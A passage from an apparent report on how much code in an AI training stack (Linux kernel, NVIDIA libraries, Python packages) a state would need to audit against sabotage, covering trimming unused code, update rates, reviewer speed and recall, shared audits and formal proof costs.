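| Slurm (scheduler) | 0.5 million | Probably, or a similar scheduler |
| containerd and runc (container runtime) | 0.3 million | Probably, or similar tools |
| Total | 13.8 million | – |

The last column follows from how the KTH researchers built their stack. Their shared layer includes container tools, and the jobs they covered include coordinating training runs. A C library or a Python interpreter would appear only if they had chosen it as a project, since package managers don't normally list either as a dependency.

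The layers below the lean stack come to about 46 million lines, of which the kernel accounts for 32.45 million. The sizes of the two compilers are the most uncertain. If each were twice as large as assumed, the total would rise to 56 million lines, and the kernel would still account for more than half. Choosing Kubernetes over Slurm would add perhaps another million or two.

### The parts of NVIDIA's software that are closed

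NVIDIA publishes the source of some of its software and ships the rest as binaries, which contain machine code that people can't easily read. In 2022, it released the source of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the kernel. Its newest data-centre GPUs work only with this open version. NVIDIA also publishes the source of NCCL and of CUTLASS, which is a collection of building blocks for matrix multiplication.

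| Component | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Connect the GPU to Linux | Open |
| NCCL | Moves data between GPUs | Open |
| CUTLASS | Building blocks for matrix multiplication | Open |
| CUDA user-space driver | Passes work from programs to the kernel modules | Closed |
| cuBLAS | Ready-made matrix operations | Closed |
| cuDNN | Ready-made neural-network operations | Closed, apart from a thin open front end |
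| ptxas | Final compiler for GPU code | Closed |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the chip | Closed |

An auditor who reads all the code in NVIDIA's open kernel modules sees the requests that Linux sends to the GPU, but not the program that carries them out. On recent GPUs, much of the driver's work has moved from the main processor to a small processor on the GPU. NVIDIA supplies that processor's firmware in binary files of tens of megabytes, and the open modules can't operate the GPU without it.

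A project can't avoid closed code by writing its own GPU programs either. Triton translates a program into PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents. The closed compiler ptxas, or a similar one inside the driver, translates the PTX into instructions for a particular GPU. A bug in ptxas could make a calculation wrong even if the program and its translation into PTX are correct.

The closed libraries are large. On PyPI, the Linux download of cuBLAS 12.4.5.8 is about 363 MB, and that of cuDNN 9.1.0.70 is about 665 MB. Download size is a poor guide to lines of code, because a library can contain many versions of the same operation, each tuned for a different GPU or matrix shape, and a short piece of source code can produce hundreds of them. For example, the download of NCCL 2.21.5 is about 189 MB, but its published source is only a small fraction of that size.

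### Why binaries take longer to examine

When a compiler produces a binary for release, it removes most of what helps a reader, including comments and variable names. It may also merge functions or reorder their steps to make them run faster. An analyst can use a disassembler to list the individual instructions, or a decompiler to reconstruct something that resembles the source. She then has to work out what each piece of data means before she can judge whether the code handles it safely, whereas someone reading the source can learn most of this from the names.

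GPU code is even harder to audit, because analysts have mature decompilers for ordinary processors but much weaker tools for NVIDIA's GPU instructions, which the company documents only briefly. An auditor also can't add monitoring code to the firmware and run the altered copy, because the GPU checks the firmware for NVIDIA's digital signature before running it. NVIDIA's licence terms restrict reverse engineering, so a company would need legal advice or permission before it started.

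Testing can cover part of the gap. An auditor can run cuBLAS on millions of matrices and check that the results match those of a slow open-source program, within rounding error. This would expose frequent errors, but it would probably miss a fault that appears only for one rare matrix shape or after a job has run for several weeks, and a saboteur would have good reason to choose such a fault. For the most sensitive operations, a project could replace cuBLAS with open code built on CUTLASS or Triton, though this code would run somewhat slower and still depend on ptxas.

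### Negotiating access to the source

Unlike most companies, a state can ask the supplier for the code. Microsoft has let governments inspect the Windows source code under controlled conditions since 2003. Huawei paid for a centre in Britain, opened in 2010, where security-cleared staff examined the source code of its telecoms equipment, overseen by a government-led board.

The main weakness of such arrangements is the difficulty of confirming that the software in use was built from the code inspected. Staff at the British centre struggled for years to confirm this for the software in British networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably give the same result twice. A government negotiating with NVIDIA should therefore ask for the build tools and instructions as well as the source, so that its own staff can compile cuBLAS or the firmware and compare the result with what NVIDIA ships.

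The terms of access would affect the cost of the audit as much as the access itself. Suppliers often prefer to show source code in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection. If the agreement didn't allow automated tools in that room, people would have to read all the code themselves. The state would also want access to every later version and to the history of changes, which shows who added each line and when.

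The United States is best placed to get such terms, since NVIDIA is an American company that needs export licences and sells to federal agencies. Other countries would have less leverage and might have to settle for documentation and supervised tests. Secrecy is less effective at keeping the code from attackers than from auditors. In February 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and leaked material that the company confirmed was proprietary. A hostile intelligence service could have source code that the project it is targeting has never seen.

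## How much of the code needs review, at first and after each update?

The lean stack has about 8 million lines of code and the layers below it about 46 million, but any one project uses only part of each. In tests of common AI frameworks, between 46 and 72 percent of the compiled CPU code never ran. A server with a tailored Linux kernel might need about 5 million of the kernel's 32 million lines, but that estimate rests on assumptions. An auditor worried about sabotage can skip less than these figures suggest, because an attacker can hide code in files that run only during installation or building. Each new version adds code to review, and the pace of change seems to be rising.

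### Finding the code that a project doesn't use

An audit of the Linux kernel should start with the build configuration, a list of thousands of options that set which features to include. Some options control whole files, while others control a few lines inside a file, which the compiler skips unless the option is on. Jbara and Feitelson, computer scientists at the Hebrew University, found that some options appear more than a thousand times in the code, and that there are significant mismatches between the code and the configuration system. An auditor should therefore record which files and lines the compiler actually processes, rather than infer them from the option names.

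Few people choose the Linux kernel's thousands of options by hand. A guide in the kernel documentation, *How to quickly build a trimmed Linux kernel*, starts from an existing configuration, and the kernel's build tools can then switch off every driver module that the running machine hasn't loaded. The resulting configuration is tailored to that machine and the modules it had loaded at the time. *MultiK* (2019), which describes a way to give each application its own reduced kernel, warns that manually maintained lists of options soon go out of date as the applications and the kernel change.

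Tracing works for other software too. The auditor runs a program on typical work and logs the files it opens or the functions it calls. Anything missing from the log is a candidate for removal. But a trace covers only what happened while it was running, so if no GPU failed during the test, the code that recovers from a failed GPU looks unused. According to *MultiK*, every system for reducing a kernel in this way needs a complete profile of what the applications use.

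The third method, static reachability, analyzes the code without running it. A tool starts from the entry points, such as the function that begins a training run, and lists every function they can call, then every function those can call, until it finds no more. Indirect calls, where the program chooses a function while it is running, are the hard cases. A C program may take the function's address from a variable, and a Python program may look the function up by name. A cautious tool has to keep every function that such a call might reach, so static analysis tends to keep too much code, unlike tracing, which tends to miss some.

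An auditor could combine static analysis with run-time checks to sort code by priority. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes a tool that uses this combination to work out which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a program can make. It finds direct calls in the compiled program and indirect ones in the source, then checks the doubtful cases at run time. The auditor could give the closest reading to functions that ran, delete those that nothing can reach, and decide case by case about those that could run but didn't.

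### How much of the kernel a server needs

A server needs only a fraction of the kernel's drivers, and a project that builds its own kernel can leave out the rest. The directory sizes for Linux 6.6 give a rough estimate of how much code would remain on an x86 server.

| Part of Linux 6.6 | Lines of code | Share kept (assumed) | Lines kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 17.63 million | A tenth | 1.76 million |
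| Processor architectures | 3.18 million | x86 only | 0.40 million |
| File systems | 1.08 million | A third | 0.36 million |
| Shared definitions, central code, general routines and encryption | 1.34 million | All | 1.34 million |
| Networking and memory management | 1 million (assumed) | All | 1.00 million |
| Total | – | – | 4.9 million |

The main uncertainty is how many of the drivers to keep. Keeping a fifth of them instead of a tenth would raise the total to 6.6 million lines. A cluster of identical machines should need less than a tenth, because it has only a few types of network card and storage device.

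### How much of the AI software runs

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) measured unused files in 15 containers that trained, tuned or served models with PyTorch or TensorFlow. They logged which files each container opened, deleted the rest, and compared the original and reduced versions of three containers on the same work. One of the three trained an image model for 13 days, and the model reached the same accuracy in both versions.

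In 13 of the 15 containers, more than half of the data was unnecessary. The highest share was 80 percent, in a PyTorch container that shrank from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB, and the lowest was 36 percent. The method keeps a whole file if the program opens it even once, so it misses unused code inside large libraries. Another tool that the researchers tried removed too much, including GPU libraries that the programs needed, and the containers stopped working.

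Two of the same researchers, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), later looked for unused code inside the libraries in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*. They ran ten workloads on PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers, a library for running language models. Their tool recorded which CPU functions each workload used. It identified the GPU functions by intercepting the request that a program makes to NVIDIA's driver the first time it uses each one. The tool then overwrote the unused code with zeros, and the researchers reran each workload to check that the results were the same.

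When vLLM served a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, 93 percent of the CPU functions were unnecessary. The other 7 percent made up 32 percent of the CPU code by size. Size is a better guide to an auditor's workload than the number of functions, because longer functions take longer to read.

The tool removed 72 percent of the GPU code, but this reduces the amount of source code auditors must read by much less. In all ten workloads, more than 80 percent of the removed blocks were for other types of GPU. One PyTorch library contained code for six GPU architectures. A compiler can produce all six versions from largely the same source, so removing five of them shrinks the download but barely shortens the source.

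Zhang and Ali-Eldin also compared five workloads that shared one version of PyTorch's main GPU library. For each pair, they divided the number of functions that both workloads used by the number that either used. The result was 0.73 to 0.96 for CPU functions but only 0.06 to 0.42 for GPU functions. An audit of the CPU code for one model would therefore cover most of the CPU code that another model uses, but a new model could use mostly different GPU functions.

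If a third of the lean stack's code is in use, about 2.7 million of its 8.2 million lines need review. This estimate is loose because the measurements cover compiled libraries, while much of the lean stack is Python, and because they come from machines with one or eight GPUs. A training run on thousands of GPUs would also use code for coordinating machines and recovering from failures.

### Why sabotage keeps more code in scope

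Removing unused code is a good defence against accidental flaws, because nobody can exploit a function that isn't there. In the 15 containers, the unnecessary files held between 66 and 99 percent of the known vulnerabilities. Noting that code is unused but leaving it in place doesn't give the same protection. *KASR* (2018), which describes a system for removing unused code from a running kernel, points out that such code stays in memory, where an attacker can target it.

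A saboteur could also tamper with the steps that install or build a program, which a trace of the finished program would not show because they end before the trace begins. Some Python packages run a script when installed from source. Build files determine which source files go into a program and can run their own commands. Test data can hide malicious files. In the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, the attacker hid part of the backdoor in test files, which the build scripts then unpacked.

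A trace can miss even code in the finished program if that code runs only when triggered by a certain date or cluster size. Static analysis is more likely to keep such code in scope because the program still contains a path to it. An auditor looking for backdoors should therefore not rely on a trace alone to decide what to skip.

Some packages contain files that aren't in their public repository. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, found at least one such file in 34.3 percent of the PyPI updates they examined. Most of these files have innocent explanations. Nearly half were C and C++ headers generated by a tool, and 7.4 percent were compiled binaries. But 16.3 percent were Python files, which someone who read only the repository would miss.

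The safest order is to delete unneeded code and tests from the source first, then build the rest on an isolated machine and install only the result. The build scripts and compilers still need review, because they run during the build even if the finished program doesn't use them. Deleting code from the source works better than overwriting parts of a binary, as Zhang and Ali-Eldin's tool does. The altered binary no longer matches a copy that someone else built from the same source, and the project has to trust the tool that altered it.

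### How fast the code changes

Including comments and blank lines, Linux grew from 39.8 million lines in version 6.13 to 43.2 million in the first test version of 7.2. That is about 370,000 lines per release, close to the average of 400,000 that Leemhuis gives in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Growth has recently been faster. Between 7.1 and the 7.2 test version, sk measured an increase of about 563,000 lines.

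These figures are net, lines added minus lines removed, so they understate how much an auditor has to read. During the main development period for Linux 7.1, for example, developers removed 138,000 lines of old network drivers, but the kernel still grew by about 259,000 lines, according to the Phoronix figures that SoylentNews reproduces. Older records list both lines added and lines removed. The first two rows below come from Larabel (2018), in *The Linux Kernel Has Grown By 225k Lines of Code*, and the third from Corbet (2019), in *Some 5.1 development statistics*.

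| Period or release | Lines added | Lines removed | Net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.91 million | 1.39 million | 2.53 million |
| January to mid-September 2018 | 2.23 million | 2.00 million | 0.23 million |
| Linux 5.1 (2019, nearly complete) | 0.545 million | 0.289 million | 0.256 million |

In 2018, the number of lines developers added was almost ten times the net growth in lines. The added lines are the best measure of how much there is to read, because a comparison of two versions counts an edited line as one removal and one addition. The removals also need a quick check.

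Much of the new kernel code is irrelevant to any one server. It's FOSS reports in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* that drivers made up roughly two thirds of the changes in Linux 7.4, counting AMD's register definitions. The kernel gained about 455,000 lines of code in the merge window, the two weeks in which Linus Torvalds accepts new features for a release. If developers added 2.1 lines for each line of net growth, as in Linux 5.1, they added about 970,000 lines, of which about 320,000 were outside the drivers. At five or six releases a year, an auditor following every release would have to read 1.6 to 1.9 million lines a year, which is a lot compared with the 5 million lines in a trimmed kernel.

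According to Zhang and colleagues, PyTorch grew by an average of 0.4 million lines a year up to about the start of 2024. That is about a fifth of its estimated 1.8 million lines. vLLM publishes new versions every few weeks, and a team can find out how many lines have changed by comparing the version it runs with the one it plans to install.

Most updates to smaller packages are short. The median PyPI update in Imtiaz and Williams's study changed about 77 lines. If we assume that each of the lean stack's 200 other packages has ten updates of this size a year, the total is about 154,000 changed lines a year. The true figure is probably higher, because a few very large updates can add more lines than hundreds of typical ones.

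### Is AI making the code change faster?

The number of kernel changes has risen with every release since Linux 7.0. According to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*, developers submitted 12,468 commits (recorded changes) in the merge window for 7.0 and 19,671 in the one for 7.4, a 58 percent increase. Phoronix attributes much of the rise to AI. Torvalds agrees that AI tools are a main cause, but thinks developers may also have hurried to get features into a version they expected to receive long-term support.

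Part of this increase comes from AI systems that review existing code. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Torvalds said such reviews were producing many of the late fixes to Linux 7.2. The article adds that people still wrote and submitted the fixes. Auditing by some people can therefore create more code for others to audit.

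Better evidence on AI and output comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the main code. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

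AI was probably not responsible for all of this. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase linked to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much, so even this figure may partly reflect which developers were keenest. The company also paid for AI tools without usage limits, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

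Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but in older ones output rose by only 12 percent, which was too little to distinguish from chance. This is a reason to expect Linux and PyTorch to grow more slowly than younger projects such as vLLM, although Linux's recent commit counts suggest that older projects are affected too.

### How much review an update has already had

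An auditor could save time if a package's developers had already reviewed each other's changes carefully. Imtiaz and Williams used data from late 2021 to check how often this happens in the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. They selected up to ten of the latest updates to each package. Their tool compared consecutive versions, traced each changed line to a commit in the repository, and checked GitHub for signs that a second person was involved. It could analyse 24,944 updates, about three quarters of those selected.

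| | Fully reviewed | Partly reviewed | Not reviewed | Median share of changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four registries | 11.0% | 52.5% | 36.5% | 27.2% |
| PyPI | 24.3% | 45.7% | 30.0% | 52.7% |

Most packages had either nearly all or almost none of their changes reviewed. In small teams, the maintainers often reviewed outsiders' changes but not their own. Some well-run projects, including NumPy, fell just short of full coverage because developers had skipped review when copying an already reviewed change to another branch or editing a configuration file.

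The definition of review was generous. About 40 percent of the commits counted as reviewed qualified because a second account had merged or committed the change, which doesn't prove that anyone read it. An attacker with two accounts could also pass this test. The results are more useful for setting priorities, since it makes sense to start by reading packages whose maintainers never check each other's work.

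In version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, 54 percent of commits named a reviewer and 9.4 percent named a tester, according to a copy of LWN's statistics on dr.molodetz.nl. Someone may still have read the other commits, because a maintainer normally accepts each change before it reaches Torvalds. But maintainers are under pressure. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* reports that 3,021 developers contributed to that version, 807 of them for the first time. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, said his team was "completely overwhelmed" and was using several AI models to help with reviews.

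The company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality hadn't collapsed. But a well-hidden backdoor wouldn't show up in that measure, because developers would have no reason to reverse a change that seemed to work.

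### What shared audits can save

Several organisations use the same packages, so they could divide the reading between them. Mozilla's cargo-vet supports this for Rust. An auditor records which version of a package she has read and what standard it met, and other organisations can import her record. She can also certify only the changes between two versions, which is enough to cover the new version if someone has already audited the earlier one. Auditors using the tool read the published package, not just the repository, so they also see files that exist only in the package.

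Organisations could each read far less code by sharing the review. The 200 other packages in the lean stack total about 5.4 million lines. Five organisations that each read all of them would read 27 million lines between them. If they split the packages evenly, each would read about 1.1 million.

In practice the savings would be smaller. Most AI packages are in Python or C++, which cargo-vet doesn't cover, and organisations would use different versions and want different standards. A state that fears sabotage may also refuse to rely on a foreign company's auditor, who could miss a backdoor or be working for the attacker. The state could still use the auditor's record to decide what to read first, or ask for two independent audits of the most sensitive packages.

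### Freezing versions or installing updates

Freezing the software at its audited versions leaves known flaws in place, and each public fix shows attackers where to look in the older version. Installing every update closes those flaws but brings in code that the auditors haven't read. Even updates meant to fix flaws can introduce new ones.

In November 2026, late in the testing of Linux 7.4, a maintainer sent Linus Torvalds an update with 41,197 new lines for ext4, a widely used Linux file system. The maintainer described most of its bug fixes as AI-generated. Torvalds accepted the update but complained that both people and AI keep adding bugs when they fix things, according to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026). He argued that bugs that stay hidden for years are subtle, so their fixes are likely to be subtle too.

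Long-term support versions of the kernel are a compromise, because they change much less than the main version. But developers have to adapt many fixes to the older code, and each adapted fix needs its own review. Some of the copied changes that lowered NumPy's score in Imtiaz and Williams's study were adapted fixes of this kind.

The best time to install updates may differ between training and serving. A training cluster can have very little contact with the outside world, so a project could freeze its software during a run and update between runs. A serving system constantly takes input from strangers, so fixing a known flaw is more urgent. For updates that don't fix a serious flaw, waiting a week or two does little harm and gives other users time to notice a malicious release.

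When a fix is urgent, the project can apply it to the frozen version and leave out the rest of the update. About 38,000 of the changed lines in the ext4 update were in test files, which normal builds skip, leaving about 3,500 lines elsewhere. A server that uses ext4 would need only some of those, and one that uses a different file system would need none.

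## How fast can people review code, and how much do they find?

A careful reviewer reads about 200 lines of code an hour and, in favourable conditions, finds slightly more than half of the ordinary defects. The share of security flaws found is less certain and probably lower, and adding reviewers raises it by less than it would if each reviewer found flaws independently. Few people can read carefully all day, so one reviewer might cover about 176,000 lines a year, reading each line once. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who can do this work well.

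### Review speed at Cisco

The best-known advice on review speed comes from Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is the company's own summary of a ten-month study that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers at Cisco used Smart Bear's tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product before adding it to the main code. The study covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code.

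Smart Bear advises reviewers to take on 200 to 400 lines at a time, read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It suspects that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour isn't really looking at the code. Cisco's developers often exceeded these limits. The average review covered 1,280 lines, though a few huge changes may account for much of that.

The tool logged defects, but Smart Bear didn't fully trust the log. According to Conley's blog post on the full study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the company's researchers picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. They counted any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so renaming a variable for clarity could count as much as fixing a crash. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and 61 percent of the reviews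 found none. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, 87 percent of reviews found fewer defects per line than average.

Reading speed may not be the whole cause. Reviewers weren't assigned speeds at random, and easy code is both quicker to read and less likely to contain mistakes. A change that renames a variable in 500 places takes less time to review and contains fewer defects than a short change to the code that coordinates two processes. As Conley points out, Smart Bear also had no control group, so its claim that the tool let reviewers find defects faster rests on a comparison with other organisations' code.

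Reviewers also found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, which suggests that an auditor should budget by hours. At that rate, someone reading 500 lines an hour finds 30 defects per 1,000 lines, and someone reading 1,000 lines an hour finds 15.

In about 15 percent of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and these reviews found almost no defects. After reading 300 of them, Smart Bear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes led reviewers to check the explanation instead of the code. The study doesn't report how many defects were found in annotated lines, which would show which explanation is right. An auditor of outside software has more reason to worry about this than Cisco did, because whoever planted a flaw may also have written the comments. One precaution is to remove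 the comments before the first reading.

The Cisco developers were also reviewing changes to a product they knew, and could ask the author what a line was for. Someone auditing a GPU library for the first time has to work out its design before judging any of it. Smart Bear's figures are therefore better treated as upper limits for an audit than as typical speeds.

### Slower reading at Lucent

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) gives a better idea of the total work involved. It describes a randomised experiment at the telecoms company Lucent, where developers held 88 inspections of a new compiler over 18 months. The compiler had about 65,000 lines, and they inspected the 55,000 that were new. They skipped the other 10,000, which came from a prototype, because the company didn't normally inspect reused code. The same rule would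 exclude almost all the code in an audit of an AI stack.

The researchers formed teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Each reviewer first read a unit of about 300 lines alone, usually for no more than two hours. The team then met with the code's author to go through it together.

The median effort in the Lucent study was 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, or about 45 lines per person-hour, far below Smart Bear's figures. Much of the gap is because Smart Bear's advice describes one reader's pace, while the Lucent total includes every reviewer's time, the author's time and the meetings, all of which a team's budget has to cover. The median yield was 12 defects per 1,000 lines.

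Only 13 percent of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone were true defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or readability. The median inspection took 21 working days from the request to the finished repairs, and much of that time was spent waiting for people to be free.

Porter and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many defects the compiler contained. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) comes closer to measuring it. The study analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own work and record their time and defects. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in the code. Speed still mattered after adjusting for each developer's ability, so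 this is better evidence than Smart Bear's that slower reading helps.

These reviewers were checking their own programs, though. They already knew what the code was supposed to do, which an outside auditor has to learn, but they could also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Half is a reasonable guess for the share of ordinary defects that reviewers find, but it is optimistic for security flaws in somebody else's code.

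### Looking for security flaws

An ordinary defect often makes a program do the wrong thing in normal use, but a security flaw may have no effect until an attacker sends an unusual input. The reviewer therefore has to imagine uses the author never intended. Developers who review code at work commonly report that they lack the training for this. They also find it hard to check third-party libraries and to see how separate parts of a program combine to create a weakness.

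Finifter and Wagner timed a security review in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*. Nine professional teams had each spent 30 hours building a small website to the same specification. Finifter reviewed all nine for seven kinds of flaw, and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing a working attack. He covered 21,169 lines in 26 hours, or about 810 an hour. His speed ranged from 302 to 1,605 lines an hour across the nine sites.

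This work went faster than an audit of an AI stack would, partly because some of the lines were fixed web pages or generated code and the reviewer already knew what every site was meant to do. Practice may also have helped. He averaged about 630 lines an hour over the first five sites and 1,170 over the last four, though the researchers' test of whether later reviews took less time fell just short of statistical significance. They expect a review of a kernel module to be much slower.

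The researchers then ran an automated tool that attacks a website without access to its code. Finifter and the tool found 91 flaws in total.

| Found by | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The reviewer only | 52 |
| The tool only | 20 |
| Both | 19 |

The reviewer found 71 of the 91 flaws, or 78 percent, but that overstates his recall because the 91 exclude any flaws that both methods missed. The tool's findings can serve as a separate test, and he found 19 of the 39 flaws that the tool found, or 49 percent. Even that figure depends heavily on one site, which had no protection against attackers running their own scripts in other users' browsers and accounted for 18 of the 19. On the other eight sites, he found only one of the 18 flaws that the tool found.

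Finifter and Wagner looked into the 20 flaws that the reviewer missed. For eight, he had caught a similar flaw elsewhere in the same site, so he knew what to look for but overlooked these. Another eight were in the frameworks that the teams had built on, which he hadn't reviewed. He may have lacked the skill to find the remaining four. The framework flaws matter most here because an AI project's dependencies play the same role as those frameworks, and a reviewer who leaves them out of scope can still miss flaws in the system, even after reading everything else well.

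His results come from one person with experience of security reviews. To see how much reviewers differ, he, Wagner and four colleagues later paid 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the 30 found all seven. Developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate, so a project that hires by years of experience may not get the reviewers it wants. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the reviewers who find the most may also create the most triage work.

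Reviewers miss some flaws through inattention and others through lack of knowledge. In a different experiment, many developers who had overlooked a vulnerability found it once they were told it was there, but 60 participants still couldn't. Real auditors never get such a specific hint. A checklist is the nearest substitute, and the evidence for checklists is mixed. *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* (Hatton, 2008) compared 308 inspections of the same code and found no statistically significant benefit from checklists.

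### What more reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw. The probability that she misses it is 1 − *p*. If *k* reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the probability that at least one finds it is:

*Recall of k reviewers = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If we assume *p* is 30 percent, two reviewers would find 51 percent of the flaws and four would find 76 percent. Finding 95 percent would take nine reviewers. Each extra reviewer does as much work as the one before but finds fewer new flaws, because fewer remain.

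The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and no chance of finding any in the other half, perhaps because nobody on the team understands how GPUs combine their results. One reviewer still finds 30 percent of the flaws on average, but the team can never find more than 50 percent.

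| Reviewers | All flaws equally easy to find | Half of the flaws invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

Smaller differences in difficulty have a similar effect. The flaws that remain after each reading are mostly the hard ones, so the next reviewer finds a smaller share of them than her average. If two or more independent reviewers have the same average recall, any variation in difficulty means that together they find fewer flaws than the formula gives. Shared training lowers the total further, because people who learned from the same books and tools tend to look in the same places.

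Reviewers can have high average recall and still be likely to leave a flaw for an attacker to find. If the code contains seven flaws and four reviewers together have a 76 percent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find all seven is about 15 percent. With eight reviewers it is about 66 percent. Both figures assume that detections are independent.

Lucent's results fit the formula badly. Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Porter and colleagues found that two reviewers rarely noted the same defect, so overlap doesn't explain this. Larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and some of those may have described real defects. Splitting four people into two teams of two didn't help either. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

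An audit can avoid part of this problem by keeping each reviewer's findings separate and triaging all of them, rather than dropping some in a meeting. It can also combine different methods. On the nine websites, an outside attack tool added 20 flaws to the reviewer's 71, and a second person with the same background might have missed those 20.

Repeated professional audits also miss flaws. Respected auditors examined OpenVPN, a widely used program for private network connections, in 2017 and 2023 and reported mostly minor problems. Google's automated testing service had also fed it malformed input for years. When the security firm SRLabs later audited version 2.7, its team expected to find almost nothing but still found flaws. Some of the code in that version was written after the earlier audits, so some of the flaws may not have existed then.

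### What professional auditors cover

Three public reports by the German firm X41 D-Sec state how much effort its audits of infrastructure software took. *Source Code Audit of BIND 9* (2024) and *Source Code Audit on Unbound DNS Server* (2019) cover two programs that look up internet addresses. *Source Code Audit on the in-toto Framework* (2023) covers software that records how a program was built, so users can check it. The hours below assume eight-hour days. The last column is calculated, not a count of what the auditors read.

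| Software | Auditors | Person-days | Hours | Issues found | Lines that one reading at 200 an hour would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | 2 | 60 | 480 | 8 | 96,000 |
| Unbound | 5 | 44 | 352 | 25 | 70,400 |
| in-toto | 3 | 24 | 192 | 8 | 38,400 |

Auditors also spend time planning, testing and writing the report, so the real coverage at that speed would be lower. BIND 9 is almost certainly too large for its auditors to have read it all carefully. If 300,000 lines were in scope, which is an assumed figure, the team would have had to read 625 lines an hour for all 480 hours. ISC, which develops BIND 9, began the audit with an online workshop to discuss which areas the auditors should focus on. Dividing a program's full size by the length of its audit therefore mixes careful reading of some parts with little or no reading of others, and gives a rate unsuitable for planning a complete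 review.

Auditors can read all of a small program closely. X41 D-Sec also audited python-tuf, which protects software updates from tampering and had only 1,400 lines at its release. One reading at 200 lines an hour takes seven hours, so a single auditor could go through it several times in a week. The Update Framework's *Python-tuf source code audit* (2022) lists one issue of medium severity and three of low severity. The developers had replaced 4,700 lines of older code with those 1,400, so every later auditor had 70 percent less to read.

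The number of issues an audit finds is weak evidence of its recall, because it also depends on the quality of the code. The three audits in the table found 41 issues in 1,024 hours, or one every 25 hours, while Finifter found a flaw about every 22 minutes. But Finifter was reviewing websites written in 30 hours, whereas X41 D-Sec was reviewing software that specialists had maintained for years. Finding eight issues in BIND 9 could mean the code was good, the auditors missed a lot, or both.

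### The price of a proof

Formal proof gives much stronger assurance but takes far more work per line. The standard example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, according to Klein (2009). The proof shows that the C code always follows its specification, which means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes if the proof's assumptions hold.

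*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts the kernel's original correctness proof at 20 person-years, or 435 lines of C per person-year. At 1,760 working hours a year, each line took about four hours, roughly 800 times as long as reading it once at 200 lines an hour. A later proof that the kernel prevents one program's data from leaking to another took a further 40.7 person-months.

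Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years and that repeating it would take less than 10. It also cites a rule of thumb that conventional high-level security certification costs $1,000 a line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million and give less assurance.

Even at the original rate, proving a package of 27,000 lines correct would take 62 person-years. That is the average size of the KTH stack's dependencies. The estimate assumes that effort grows only in proportion to the code and that the package is as suitable for proof as seL4. Neither is likely, since seL4's developers wrote the kernel with the proof in mind.

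The assumptions behind the security proofs would also be a problem in an AI cluster. Klein and colleagues assume that direct memory access is switched off, but GPUs and fast network cards depend on it to read and write memory without going through the processor. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so information about one program might still leak to another through how long an operation takes. A project could use a proven kernel for a small, isolated job such as guarding keys, but it couldn't simply run PyTorch on one and keep the guarantee.

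### What one reviewer can read in a year

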